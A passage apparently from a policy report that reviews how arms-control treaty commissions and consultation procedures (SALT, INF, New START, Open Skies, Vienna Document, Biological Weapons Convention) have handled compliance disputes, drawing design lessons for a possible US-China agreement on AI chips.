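The first of these commissions, the Standing Consultative Commission, came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1972. It dealt with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and with an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. Neither provided for inspections, and the two countries relied on satellites, radars and other remote monitoring. Their treaties have also required data exchanges and on-site inspections only since the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. An anomaly in the 1970s was therefore usually something in a satellite picture or a radio signal, and the commission had to resolve it without a visit.

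One early Soviet complaint concerned shelters that American workers put over Minuteman missile silos. The United States had used small shelters for years to protect construction work from the weather. In 1973 it began using much larger ones, of about 2,700 square feet, while it strengthened the silos. The interim agreement forbade deliberate concealment that interfered with satellite monitoring, but exempted existing construction practices. The Soviet Union argued that the shelters amounted to concealment, and the United States said they were for protection from the weather.

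Both could be right, since shelters that kept snow off the silos also hid them from cameras. In early 1977, after discussions in the commission, the United States reduced the size of the shelters by almost half. The two sides also confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification. The United States didn't have to admit a violation, and the Soviet Union got a better view of the silos. Resolving the dispute took about four years from the appearance of the large shelters.

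The American complaint about the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, progressed faster. In 1973 and 1974, the United States noticed that an SA-5 radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles during Soviet tests. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing air defence equipment "in an ABM mode" because a country could otherwise turn hundreds of ordinary anti-aircraft sites into a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet Union replied that it had not conducted such tests and that the treaty allowed radars to be used for safety and measurement at test ranges.

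The United States raised the matter in early 1975, and the radar activity stopped soon afterwards. Sceptics could reasonably suspect that the Soviet Union had already learned what it wanted from the tests. The commission then worked on the ambiguity in the treaty, and in 1978 the two sides agreed on a more detailed account of what "testing in an ABM mode" meant, which made it harder for either side to use the same excuse again.

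In both cases, the accused government could easily change its behaviour without admitting a violation. The Americans could finish their silos under smaller shelters, and the Soviet Union could test missiles without that radar. A private commission is well suited to this sort of bargain but less suited to establishing who was right, and neither dispute ended with a ruling on that question.

### Krasnoyarsk and the 9M729

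In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so that they could warn of an attack but not easily guide a defence of the interior. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory.

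The Soviet Union said the radar would track satellites, which the treaty allowed. The United States didn't believe this because the radar closely resembled known early-warning radars. The Reagan administration made its accusation public in early 1984. The Soviet Union also complained about American radar projects in Greenland and Britain. Years of discussion in the Standing Consultative Commission produced no solution.

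The radar was in the wrong place, and the Soviet Union could correct that only by tearing it down, at great expense and with considerable embarrassment, so there was no easy compromise like a smaller shelter. In 1987 it let a group of American congressmen visit the unfinished site, and it stopped construction. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union later dismantled it.

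The Krasnoyarsk dispute ended with the treaty intact and the radar dismantled mainly because Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted better relations with the United States and was willing to disown its predecessors' decision. The commission helped somewhat by keeping the question open for six years, but it could not have made an unwilling government give way. The case is therefore weaker evidence that patient diplomacy works than is sometimes claimed.

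The dispute over the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile, ended worse. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The United States raised its suspicions with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014. The treaty's Special Verification Commission didn't meet about the dispute until November 2016 and met again in December 2017.

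For years the two governments didn't agree on which missile they were discussing. Russia said the American allegations were too vague to answer. The United States was reluctant to reveal how much it knew and didn't publicly name the 9M729 until late 2017. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it could fly 500 km. A government can fairly withhold some details to protect intelligence sources, but it can hardly complain about evasive answers if it won't identify the object it is asking about.

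Inspectors might have helped earlier, but the INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. In January 2019 Russia put what it said was the missile's launch canister on display near Moscow and invited foreign military officers. The United States and its allies stayed away, arguing that nobody could determine the missile's range by looking at a canister. Their argument was reasonable, although they would have lost little by attending. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, about six years after it had first raised the matter.

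The American evidence concerned past flight tests, which no later visit could recreate. Russia also couldn't easily prove its innocence, because a short test flight doesn't show that a missile can't go further. A commission can help two sides design a better test when both want an answer. There's little sign that Russia wanted an answer, and by the end the American government had also lost interest in saving the treaty.

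### The dispute over converted bombers and launch tubes

New START's longest compliance dispute was a Russian complaint against the United States. The treaty limited each country to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. A country could remove a launcher or bomber from the count by destroying it or by converting it so that it could no longer carry nuclear arms. In 2014 the United States announced plans to convert 30 B-52 bombers and 56 missile tubes, four on each of its missile submarines. When the limits took effect in February 2018, it had converted all the tubes and 41 B-52Hs.

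Russia said it couldn't confirm that these conversions had worked, and objected mainly that the United States might be able to reverse them. Topychkanov, in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*, puts the alleged excess at 101 units. Russia reached this figure by adding the 56 tubes, the 41 bombers, and four silos that the United States had declared to be training launchers. The official American total in September 2020 was exactly 800, so Russia's count was 901.

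The rules made this argument possible. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes the conversion and elimination procedures as "far less demanding" than START's. This made reductions cheaper, but it meant that inspectors had to judge whether a weapon could still serve a nuclear role, not whether it still existed. A country had to exhibit the first converted weapon of each type, and inspectors used what they saw to check later ones. At a base with both converted and unconverted B-52Hs, they could examine up to two converted bombers per inspection.

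The United States held that the treaty required a converted launcher to be incapable of firing a nuclear missile, but did not require the conversion to be irreversible. This seems a reasonable reading, because the treaty also allowed inspectors to return and check that nobody had undone the work. Russia's worry about reversal was also understandable. The US Senate had shown the same concern about Russian weapons when it demanded an annual report on whether any Russian conversion procedure remained ambiguous.

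Years of discussion did not settle the complaint, though it seems the commission could have resolved it as it did the Trident cover issue, with an extra inspection or an agreed way to disable some part. A more permanent conversion would have cost the United States money and reduced its flexibility, and Russia may have found the complaint useful as a bargaining point. Russia didn't treat the matter as urgent at first. It kept to the treaty and wanted to extend it, and the two countries did so for five years in February 2021.

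The same period produced a modest success. The United States had questions about whether New START covered Russia's newest weapons, and in April 2020 the Russian foreign minister confirmed that it could cover two of them, which a deputy minister identified the same day as the Sarmat missile and the Avangard glide vehicle. The commission didn't meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the two governments handled the matter through ordinary diplomatic channels. By December 2020, they had exchanged 21,293 notifications under the treaty, or about six a day since 2011.

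### When Russia stopped meeting

The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally barred American inspectors. It said that travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States and that this gave the Americans an unfair advantage. The commission existed to handle practical complaints like this one, and the two governments scheduled a session in Cairo for the end of November.

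Russia called off the New START commission's meeting the day before it was due to start. Bugos (2022), in *Russia Delays Meeting on New START*, reports that the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, gave technical and political reasons, including the war in Ukraine, and insisted that the delay was "not a cancellation, but a postponement". The commission's October 2021 meeting was its last.

On 31 January 2023, the deadline for its annual report to Congress, the State Department announced that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections. Three weeks later, President Putin said that Russia was suspending its participation. The Russian foreign ministry accused the United States of seriously violating the numerical limits, making the old conversion complaint part of the justification for the suspension. In March the United States proposed an emergency session of the commission,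 but Russia promptly refused.

According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, which covers 2024, Russia had stopped allowing inspections, attending the commission, sending notifications, updating its data and discussing telemetry. The report calls each failure a "noncompliance finding", but this was only one party's judgement. Russia had reached its own judgement about American launchers, and no board or court had the authority to rule on either.

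The United States considered Russia's failure to attend a breach in itself, because the commission had to meet twice a year unless both sides agreed to fewer sessions, and the United States had not agreed. Few violations are easier to prove, but this did not bring Russia back to the commission. In response, the United States began withholding its own data in March 2023 and its notifications in June, and called both steps lawful countermeasures. They put some pressure on Russia but also reduced what each side knew about the other.

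This left a doubt about Russia's compliance that neither government could settle alone. In September 2022 Russia had declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. In its report, the United States concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limit in 2024, but said Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. Russia said as late as December 2024 that it would respect the limits, but it declined to discuss the American concerns.

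A small excess could easily be innocent. A submarine coming out of repair with its missiles aboard might push the total over 1,550 for a few weeks. When both sides were cooperating, Russia would have notified the United States of such changes. Inspections would probably have missed a small violation. If Russia had 500 missiles and five of them carried an undeclared extra warhead, ten inspections a year of one random missile each would find at least one of the five only about 10% of the time. The State Department accepts that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty. But they would have given it a declared figure for each base and some chance of detecting a false one.

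Despite this, the commission helped officials work out how a shared rule applied to a cover, a seal or a new missile, and it did this fairly well while both governments valued the treaty. But a commission that needs both parties' consent can't compel either of them, and a US-China body for chips would have the same weakness. More precise rules on conversion might have removed one of Russia's complaints, but they probably wouldn't have prevented Russia from suspending its participation in 2023, when its stated reasons included Western support for Ukraine.

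The commission lapsed when New START expired in February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the offer did not include a return to inspections. The two countries' 1988 agreement to warn each other of long-range missile launches doesn't depend on New START, and Russia said when it suspended the treaty that it would keep giving those warnings. But the 1988 agreement gives neither country a right to ask how many warheads are on the other's missiles or to look inside a converted bomber such as the B-52H.

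## The Open Skies commission and other multilateral consultations

Any one of the more than thirty governments in the Open Skies Treaty's commission can block a decision, as either government could in the US-Russian commissions. The members still agreed on detailed rules for cameras and aircraft, but disputes over territory twice halted part of their work, and the second dispute stopped all treaty flights in 2018. The Vienna Document, which covers military activities in Europe, and the Biological Weapons Convention also let a government bring a suspicion before all the members. Meetings under these two agreements have produced few answers that both sides accepted.

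### Flights, doubts and the commission

Each member of the Open Skies Treaty may fly a set number of missions a year over the others and must accept at least as many over its own territory. The visiting team gives 72 hours' notice of its arrival and reveals its route about 24 hours before take-off. Host-country officials join the flight, both sides get the same pictures, and any other member can buy copies. *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (Spitzer 2018) explains that the treaty limits cameras to a resolution of 30 cm, which lets analysts identify military vehicles but not details such as a tank's antenna. Some commercial satellites take pictures just as sharp, but both sides watch the processing of Open Skies pictures, so neither can easily dismiss one as a fake.

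Article X of the treaty, reprinted in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), set up the Open Skies Consultative Commission. Its members consider questions about compliance and try to resolve ambiguities and differences of interpretation. Any member may put any issue relating to the treaty on the agenda. Decisions require consensus, which the treaty defines as the absence of any objection, so an indifferent government can let a decision pass by staying silent.

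The commission meets in Vienna, at the headquarters of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia. According to the OSCE, the commission holds monthly plenary meetings and has informal groups of experts on sensors, notification formats, aircraft certification and procedure. It has adopted more than 90 decisions since 1992. Annex L, which contains its working rules, also lets it consider requests from OSCE bodies for extra flights to help prevent or manage a conflict. Such a flight needs the consent of the country being overflown, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies*.

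The parties can settle many doubts at the airfield. If the hosts suspect that a visiting aircraft's camera is sharper than the treaty allows, they can ask for a demonstration flight, according to the annexes reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists. If the result doesn't satisfy them, they can propose a higher minimum altitude for that camera or prohibit the whole mission. A prohibited flight doesn't use up either side's quota, but the hosts must then take the matter to the commission and, within seven days, send every member a written explanation. This arrangement is sensible because the hosts can protect themselves immediately but have to justify prohibiting a flight to every member.

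### Agreeing on digital cameras

The commission's most useful technical decision was probably the one on digital cameras. The treaty's negotiators had written its rules for film, which commercial aerial photographers began to abandon around 2000. Members needed a way to confirm that a digital camera respected the 30 cm limit, and they couldn't do that just by inspecting the camera. The size of the patch of ground that one pixel covers depends on the aircraft's altitude:

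ground covered by one pixel = altitude × pixel width / focal length of the lens

Germany's Open Skies aircraft has cameras with pixels 4.6 micrometres wide and lenses with focal lengths from 23 to 90 mm. With the shortest lens, at 1,550 m, each pixel covers about 31 cm of ground. At half that altitude, it would cover about 15.5 cm, and the images would be sharper than the treaty allows. The limit on sharpness therefore sets a minimum altitude, which the host country's officials can check during the flight.

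The formula leaves out blur and other imperfections, so the members also required flight tests over black and white bars on the ground. *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019) describes five steps for certifying a camera. The owner carries out long test flights, submits documents on the equipment and software, and demonstrates the procedure to other members. The members then meet to resolve remaining questions, and a final event confirms the permitted altitudes. After a real mission, experts from both sides watch the pictures being processed and copied and check that the raw data has been deleted.

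The working group on sensors began intensive work on rules for digital cameras in 2006, and the commission adopted them in May 2010. The commission treated digital cameras as video sensors, which the treaty already permitted. Article X also allows the commission to update sensors without formally amending the treaty, so no parliament had to ratify the change.

The need for consensus could still cause delays when a member wanted to use the new rules. The United States took eight months to sign the certificate for Russia's first digital camera because some American agencies were suspicious of it. In September 2018, 23 countries inspected a new Russian aircraft, the Tu-214, and only the American delegation refused to approve it, giving no explanation at the time. *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reports that the United States reversed its decision eight days later, after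 what an official called an extensive review. Requiring each objector to give a technical reason might have shortened both delays, although a government determined to object can usually find one.

### Cyprus, Georgia and the year without flights

From January 2011 to July 2012 the commission couldn't make any decisions because its members disagreed about the agenda. Cyprus had applied to join the treaty in 2002, and Turkey had vetoed the application. According to Spitzer, Greece wanted every agenda to mention the application, while Turkey argued that the veto had ended the matter. Article X seems to support Greece, since it gives each member the right to have an issue placed on the agenda. But this right was of little use because Turkey could withhold its consent to the agenda.

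The treaty has some protection against such deadlocks. Every autumn, the members negotiate the next year's flight quotas. If they can't agree on a country's quotas within three weeks, the previous year's remain in force. This rule should have prevented the much more damaging failure of 2018.

That dispute began with the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, after which Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. The treaty forbids flights within 10 km of the border of a country that isn't a member. In May 2010 Russia used this rule to reject an American and Romanian flight plan along its border with Abkhazia. Every other member considered Abkhazia part of Georgia, which was a member, so in their view the rule did not apply.

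In April 2012 Georgia announced that it would no longer accept any flight with Russian participation. Spitzer points out that the treaty does not provide for this kind of selective suspension. The response was also out of proportion to the practical harm, because a camera flown high enough can photograph well beyond a 10 km strip. But Georgia cared mainly about its territory and could hardly accept Russia's reading of the rule without seeming to accept the loss of Abkhazia.

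In October 2017 Russia again asked for a flight over Georgia. Georgia refused to approve the package of quotas for 2018, and all treaty flights stopped on 1 January. The dispute over one flight prevented about a hundred others, the number members had been making each year. Members kept their crews in practice with training flights. It is unclear why the rule about the previous year's quotas didn't help, possibly because members would also have needed consensus on how to apply it.

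Russia ended the deadlock by leaving Georgia out of its requests for 2019, and the commission approved the quotas on 22 October 2018. In Interfax's *Distribution of quotas for 2019 observation flights does not remove problem* (2018), the Russian foreign ministry blamed Georgia's "totally unjustifiable breach" and reserved the right to raise the issue again. The compromise let flights resume without settling who was right about Abkhazia or the ban. The members could have avoided a year's delay by agreeing at the start to set aside the one disputed flight and approve the rest. An AI chip agreement could face a similar problem over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips and whose status China disputes.

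### The limit over Kaliningrad

Kaliningrad is a small, heavily armed part of Russia between Poland and Lithuania. In June 2014 Russia announced that Open Skies aircraft could fly no more than 500 km over it on one mission. Several members objected that the limit for a whole mission from Kubinka, near Moscow, was 5,500 km, and that the treaty did not allow Russia to set a lower limit for one region. They also pointed to Russia's duty to allow effective observation of its entire territory.

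Russia replied that 500 km was enough to photograph up to 98% of the region in one flight and to observe any location in it. It also complained that an earlier Polish flight had zigzagged over Kaliningrad for so long that it disrupted civilian air traffic. This complaint could justify better coordination with air traffic control, but it's a weaker argument for a permanent limit.

The 98% figure depends heavily on the camera and the weather. Russia's own digital system photographs a strip up to about 12.4 km wide, so a 500 km flight would cover at most 6,200 square kilometres, or about 41% of the region. Spitzer thinks a wide-angle camera at an altitude of 10 km could cover the whole region in one flight, but only under a nearly cloudless sky. He also thinks a single 500 km flight in good conditions could photograph most military sites whose location is already known. The limit would therefore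 hinder a search for something unexpected more than it would hide known bases.

The commission discussed the limit for years without reaching agreement. Other members protested against the limit but kept flying over Kaliningrad within it, which let them continue the flights without giving up their legal position. The United States formally accused Russia of a violation in June 2017. It then restricted Russian flights over Hawaii and closed some airfields to overnight stops, and Russia closed three airfields to American missions in response. These measures did not lead either side to give way.

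Patience had worked in a dispute over flights above US islands. Russia complained for years that it couldn't fly over several of them. The United States opened Hawaii in 2007 and submitted the necessary declarations for the remaining islands, including Guam, in 2016. Opening them required more paperwork and planning, but the United States didn't have to give up a legal claim.

The United States cited the Kaliningrad limit among Russia's violations when it left the treaty in November 2020. President Putin signed the law on Russia's exit the following June (Isachenkov 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*). The remaining 32 members still fly observation missions. Bosnia's defence ministry announced a German-led mission over the country for May 2026 (Avaz, *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo*). Turkey, the UK and Slovakia planned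 another for June (RTV SLON, *Ministarstvo odbrane BiH najavilo nadzorni let od 15. do 19. juna*), and a Romanian-led one was planned for September (RTV SLON, *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH*).

The commission is scheduled to meet monthly but seems to meet less often. Germany's foreign ministry records meetings in April, July and October 2025, and a review conference that October. Germany took part in twelve observation and training flights that year. The flights keep skills and equipment in use, but members can no longer use the treaty to photograph Russia, which was the main reason many of them valued it.

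### Questions about troop movements

The Vienna Document is a set of political commitments by the OSCE's members, not a treaty. Among other things, it addresses the problem that troops gathering near a border may be holding an exercise or preparing an attack. A government worried by another's unusual and militarily significant troop movements can ask for an explanation and should receive one within 48 hours. If it isn't satisfied, it can request a meeting with that government and then one open to all members, each within another 48 hours, so the whole sequence can take less than a week.

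Ukraine and other governments used this procedure in 2014, when Russian forces were taking over Crimea and gathering near the Ukrainian border. Russia said its military activities needed no special explanation and did not attend an April meeting about them. Ukraine also used a separate provision to invite foreign observers. In March, 30 states sent 56 unarmed people, but armed men stopped them from entering Crimea.

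Open Skies flights gave governments more information. According to Spitzer, Western states flew about twenty missions over the Russian side of the border between April and July 2014. The pictures could show vehicles parked in the open but not the orders their crews had received. In May, Russia invited other members to fly over Crimea as part of missions over Russia, but they declined because accepting would have implied that Crimea was part of Russia.

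In April 2021 Ukraine asked Russia about another build-up. Russia gave no satisfactory explanation and skipped the meeting that followed. Later that month, it announced that its exercises were over and that troops would return to their bases. Ukraine asked again on 11 February 2022. Russia did not answer within 48 hours, stayed away from the meetings that Ukraine then requested, and invaded on 24 February.

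Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania put similar questions to Belarus, which was hosting Russian troops for a joint exercise. Belarus answered promptly, but the three governments found its explanation inadequate. Russian forces then used Belarus as one of their routes into Ukraine, so the prompt reply did not prove that the exercise was innocent.

Russia refused to explain itself in both years but launched a full-scale invasion only in 2022, so its silence was poor evidence of what it would do next. Governments that expected the invasion relied on other intelligence. The procedure gave nobody the means to stop the troops, but it did give these governments a clear record of the refusal within days, which may have helped them persuade others that Russia was not cooperating.

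The Vienna Document remains in use among other European states. Germany carried out one inspection in 2025 and 14 additional confidence-building measures with ten countries, according to Germany's Foreign Office. But states in the OSCE's forum on military security held only informal discussions that year, in small groups without Russia and Belarus.

### Two meetings on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Article V requires members to consult one another about problems. Later conferences added a right to call a formal consultative meeting, and members have held two such meetings.

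The first case began on 21 October 1996, when the crew of a Cuban airliner saw a small American aircraft release a greyish mist over the province of Matanzas. In December, Cuban officials found *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect that damages potatoes and other crops, on a farm there. Cuba suspected that the aircraft had released the insects and asked the United States for an explanation. The United States replied in February 1997 that the pilot had used a smoke generator to make the aircraft more visible to the airliner.

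This didn't satisfy Cuba, so it called a meeting. Delegations from 74 member states met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August 1997, with a British ambassador, Ian Soutar, as chair. Cuba presented the crew's account, the aircraft's route and data on the pest's spread, but nobody had a sample of the mist. The United States argued that the insect was already spreading through the Caribbean and could have reached Cuba by natural means or through trade.

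The delegations allowed another month for written comments, and twelve governments sent them. Most of the Western governments that commented saw no causal link between the flight and the infestation. In December Soutar reported that technical complexity and the passage of time had made a definitive conclusion impossible. Cuba did not take the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States had a veto. The American explanation was more plausible, because a pest already established on nearby islands could easily have reached Cuba without help. But the meeting did not formally clear the United States.

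Russia called the second meeting in June 2022, four months after invading Ukraine. It accused Ukraine and the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Delegations from 89 member states met for a short opening session on 26 August and again from 5 to 9 September. Russia mixed requests for technical details with claims that assumed its opponents were guilty, as it had in its counter-questions about Navalny.

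Russia presented documents about pathogen collections and American funding, some of which it said it had obtained during the invasion. It also presented an American patent for a drone that could release mosquitoes and a Ukrainian company's enquiry to a Turkish drone manufacturer about spraying equipment. A patent does not show that a government built the device, and spraying equipment has many ordinary uses. The United States and Ukraine explained that the laboratories worked on public and animal health, and that the United States helped them detect outbreaks and store dangerous pathogens securely.

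A more ambiguous part of Russia's case was its claim that Ukrainian laboratories had hurriedly destroyed pathogen samples when the invasion began. This could look like an attempt to remove evidence, but the World Health Organization had advised Ukraine to destroy dangerous pathogens so that they wouldn't escape if fighting damaged a laboratory. A laboratory would therefore have had good reason to destroy its samples whether or not it was hiding something.

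Russia's case did not convince most of the governments that spoke, though China and a few others thought its questions deserved fuller answers. The final report recorded no consensus on the questions. In October Russia took the matter to the Security Council under Article VI of the convention and proposed that the Council's 15 members form a commission to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. UN disarmament officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine but had no mandate to investigate the claim.

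Both consultative meetings fulfilled the duty to consult, because members attended, exchanged information and produced a report. But delegates in Geneva could only compare the evidence that governments brought. They couldn't interview the pilot under an agreed procedure or take samples from a Ukrainian laboratory. The consensus rule also let either the accuser or the accused block any finding. The United States could therefore say in 2022 that it had answered the allegations, while Russia could say that its questions remained open. The lack of a finding helps a government that wants to keep making an accusation, as Russia has continued to do.

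## Design choices that decide whether a step is used

Governments tend to use a step when asking has few downsides for them, even if they may not get an answer. No government has demanded a challenge inspection, though the right to do so is about the strongest that any of these treaties offers. Yet both New START governments brought problems to the treaty's commission for years, even though it could decide nothing unless they both agreed. Once a step is used, its results depend more on other design choices, especially what happens if the parties disagree.

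The last two of the eight steps in the table come from the test ban treaty (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). They have no record of use because the treaty is not in force.

| Step | Who may start it | Evidence needed | Time limit | Who decides | If the parties disagree | Who finds out | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, chemical convention | Any member | A doubt or ambiguity | 10 days to answer | The asking state judges the answer | The doubt stays open, and the asking state can go to the Council | The two governments, unless one tells others | Formal questions rare, informal ones more common |
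| Challenge inspection, chemical convention | Any member | "All appropriate information" | Access within 108 hours of landing | The Council, which can only stop it | It goes ahead unless 31 of 41 members vote to stop it | The Council at once, all members later | None known |
| Complementary access, IAEA | The agency | None on declared nuclear sites, a question or inconsistency at most other places | Usually 24 hours' notice | The agency | The agency can go to its Board | The state and the agency | Probably about 100 a year |
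| Special inspection, IAEA | The agency or the state | Inadequate information, or a special report | None | The agency and the state together | The Board can demand access but can't force it | The state and the agency, then the Board | Very rare |
| Commission, New START | Either government | No set standard | Two sessions a year | Both governments | No decision | The two governments, though most written agreements were public | Regular for years, last met in 2021 |
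| Commission, Open Skies | Any member | No set standard | None for most disputes | All members, by consensus | No decision | All members | More than 90 decisions since 1992 |
| Question, test ban treaty | Any member | A concern about a possible breach | 48 hours, or 96 through the Council | The asking state judges the answer | The asking state can take the matter to the Council | The two governments, or all members if it goes through the Council | Not in force |
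| Inspection, test ban treaty | Any member | Technical data | Decision in 96 hours, arrival within 6 days | The Council | No inspection without 30 of 51 votes | All members within 24 hours | Not in force |

Eight steps are too few for statistical analysis, and the treaties differ in much more than their procedures. So the most useful comparisons are between two steps under the same organisation, because the members and weapons are the same.

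### Routine or exceptional use

The IAEA offers the best comparison of this kind. It uses complementary access about twice a week, often without needing prior suspicion, but has hardly used special inspections since North Korea refused one in 1993.

As Chalmers and Wingo point out, the test ban treaty doesn't require regular declarations or inspections, so any request for an inspection would suggest that somebody had set off a nuclear explosion. They quote the US National Academy of Sciences, which conceded that the Council might demand so much evidence "that an OSI [on-site inspection] is never called".

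Exercises can keep inspectors competent in the meantime, but they don't make it easier for one government to accuse another. NBC Namibia reported that the test ban organisation had scheduled a large exercise in Namibia for 10 October to 20 November 2026.

Routine visits have drawbacks too. They take up inspectors' time and expose innocent operators to more intrusion. They also require something to inspect regularly, such as a stock of uranium, and a ban on explosions gives inspectors little of that kind.

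### A neutral body or the parties themselves

The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that treaties differ widely in who collects information about compliance. IAEA staff do this themselves, so no government has to make the first accusation. Under the test ban treaty, the secretariat would run a worldwide network of sensors and share the data with every member, but the members would have to decide what the data meant and whether to act.

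A neutral laboratory result may also make it easier to find supporters. When 45 states questioned Russia about Navalny's poisoning, the OPCW had already confirmed the nerve agent. In October 2023 Germany asked Russia whether it had used riot control agents in combat in Ukraine. The OPCW's staff had drawn no conclusion on the matter, and only six states joined the request. Chalmers and Wingo think the difference in evidence may explain the difference in support. That is plausible, but governments also find tear gas less alarming than nerve agent.

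When the parties inspect each other, the accused state usually wants visits in return. The United States, Britain and Russia tried reciprocal visits to biological facilities under a 1992 agreement. According to Chalmers and Wingo, the Russian hosts arbitrarily denied access and gave contradictory explanations. Russian officials then toured derelict American plants and facilities belonging to the drug company Pfizer. Russia had at first expressed no concern about American compliance, but after these visits it claimed that the United States had a "mothballed capability". The arrangement had collapsed by 1995. The visits to Russia confirmed that the Soviet Union had broken the biological weapons ban, but they did not establish whether Russia was still doing so.

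A neutral body helps most when someone has to collect evidence on the territory of a state that distrusts its accuser. Two governments can sometimes do without one by agreeing on a measurement in advance, as happened with the Trident missile's cover. A state can also dispute the body's neutrality, as Iran does when it calls the IAEA political.

### Private questions, with an end date

Private questions have a better record than public ones, as the British experience with chemical declarations suggests. Chalmers and Wingo found that none of the formal cases they studied produced a clear statement of compliance or non-compliance. But governments probably ask privately about problems that are easier to explain, such as a missing record of destruction, and go public with harder ones, such as the poisoning of an opposition leader, so part of the difference would exist even if privacy had no effect.

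Privacy probably helps somewhat, because an official can correct a mistake without a public defeat, and the government that asked can accept a reasonable answer without seeming weak. But private talks can go on indefinitely. Britain gave up the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day deadline when it kept its questions informal. The test ban treaty would give a government both privacy and a deadline, since a direct question must be answered within 48 hours and neither side has to tell the Council about it. But a question sent through the Council goes to every member without delay.

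A private step therefore works best with a fixed end date, after which either party can move on without having to show that the other acted in bad faith.

### Who needs the votes

The same votes can block an inspection under one treaty's rule and allow it under another's. Suppose a 51-member council votes on an inspection, with 20 members in favour, 12 against and 19 abstaining. The inspection would fail under the test ban treaty, which requires 30 votes in favour, but would go ahead under the chemical convention's rule, which requires three-quarters of all members, or 39 votes, to stop it.

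The test ban treaty also requires a request to rest on data from the monitoring network or on technical information that a state has collected lawfully, for example with its own satellites or seismometers. A defector's story would not be enough by itself. This protects states from requests based on rumours, but many of the important leads in Syria after Assad fell came from people. Even technical evidence may not persuade a council if the state that collected it can't reveal how it did so.

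Once a test ban inspection is under way, stopping it requires a vote. The team must send a progress report within 25 days of the Council's approval, and the inspection then continues unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to end it. Drilling, the most intrusive technique, still needs 26 votes in favour. A suspected state's friends can therefore stop an inspection from starting fairly easily, but would struggle to end one that had begun to find evidence. This is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't make inspections any easier to start.

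Consensus worked reasonably well for writing technical rules, such as those for digital cameras under Open Skies, because every member had to follow them. It's a poor rule for granting access, since the suspected state can block the request. Yet no state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose voting rule is much more favourable to inspection, so the voting rule is not the only obstacle.

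### A duty to answer, and whether to ask first

The test ban treaty shows how fast a procedure could be. When a state sends a question through the Council, the Council has 24 hours to forward it, the questioned state has 48 hours to answer, and the Council has 24 hours to pass the answer back. If the asking state finds the answer inadequate, it can have the Council ask again and then request a Council meeting. Any state can also ask the Director-General for relevant information that the secretariat already holds.

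Under the nuclear test ban treaty, a government could ask another government for clarification, wait two days, ask again through the Executive Council, wait four more days, and then request an inspection, with the team due within six days. The whole sequence would take 12 days, which is as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a single exchange through its own Council. Speed matters under the test ban because inspectors would be looking for aftershocks and other signs that fade. A long deadline is easier to justify when the evidence is in old records.

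The treaty's negotiators disagreed for three years about whether a state should have to seek clarification before requesting an inspection. Chalmers and Wingo describe several positions. Some delegations wanted clarification to come first "as a rule", with a scientific group assessing the answer before the Council considered the inspection request. Others feared that the evidence would fade during the clarification process. Some pointed out that the Council could consider a request while the suspected state was still answering, and some would have dropped the separate section on clarification.

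The final text encourages clarification first but doesn't require it. But a state requesting an inspection must report the results of any attempt at clarification or explain why it made none. The Director-General must then immediately ask the suspected state for an explanation, and that state has 72 hours to reply. The Council must decide whether to approve the inspection within 96 hours of receiving the request, so it might have only about a day to study the reply.

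This is better than either requiring clarification or leaving it out. The suspected state always gets a chance to explain, but it can't delay the vote by explaining slowly. The IAEA's Additional Protocol uses a similar approach in urgent cases. But nobody has defined what counts as a good reason for not asking first, so a hesitant Council member could reject almost any reason as inadequate.

That uncertainty could matter politically because Israel, India and Pakistan all wanted compulsory clarification, and the treaty can't enter into force until they ratify it. In 2002 a working group of the treaty's preparatory commission started to draft guidelines and template letters for clarification, but it shelved them a year later. The organisation has since practised inspections, but it has no agreed procedure for clarification, which should normally come first and would ideally resolve most cases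 without an inspection.

Answering in 48 hours also requires domestic preparation, because a mining company or a laboratory may have the explanation. New Zealand's *Nuclear-Test-Ban Act 1999*, for example, provides for "clarification inspections".

A duty to answer by a fixed deadline is worth having because silence after the deadline is a breach that every member can see without inspecting anything. The duty can't guarantee a useful answer, though. Russia met its deadlines in both Navalny cases without satisfying anyone who had asked.

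### A way to close the case

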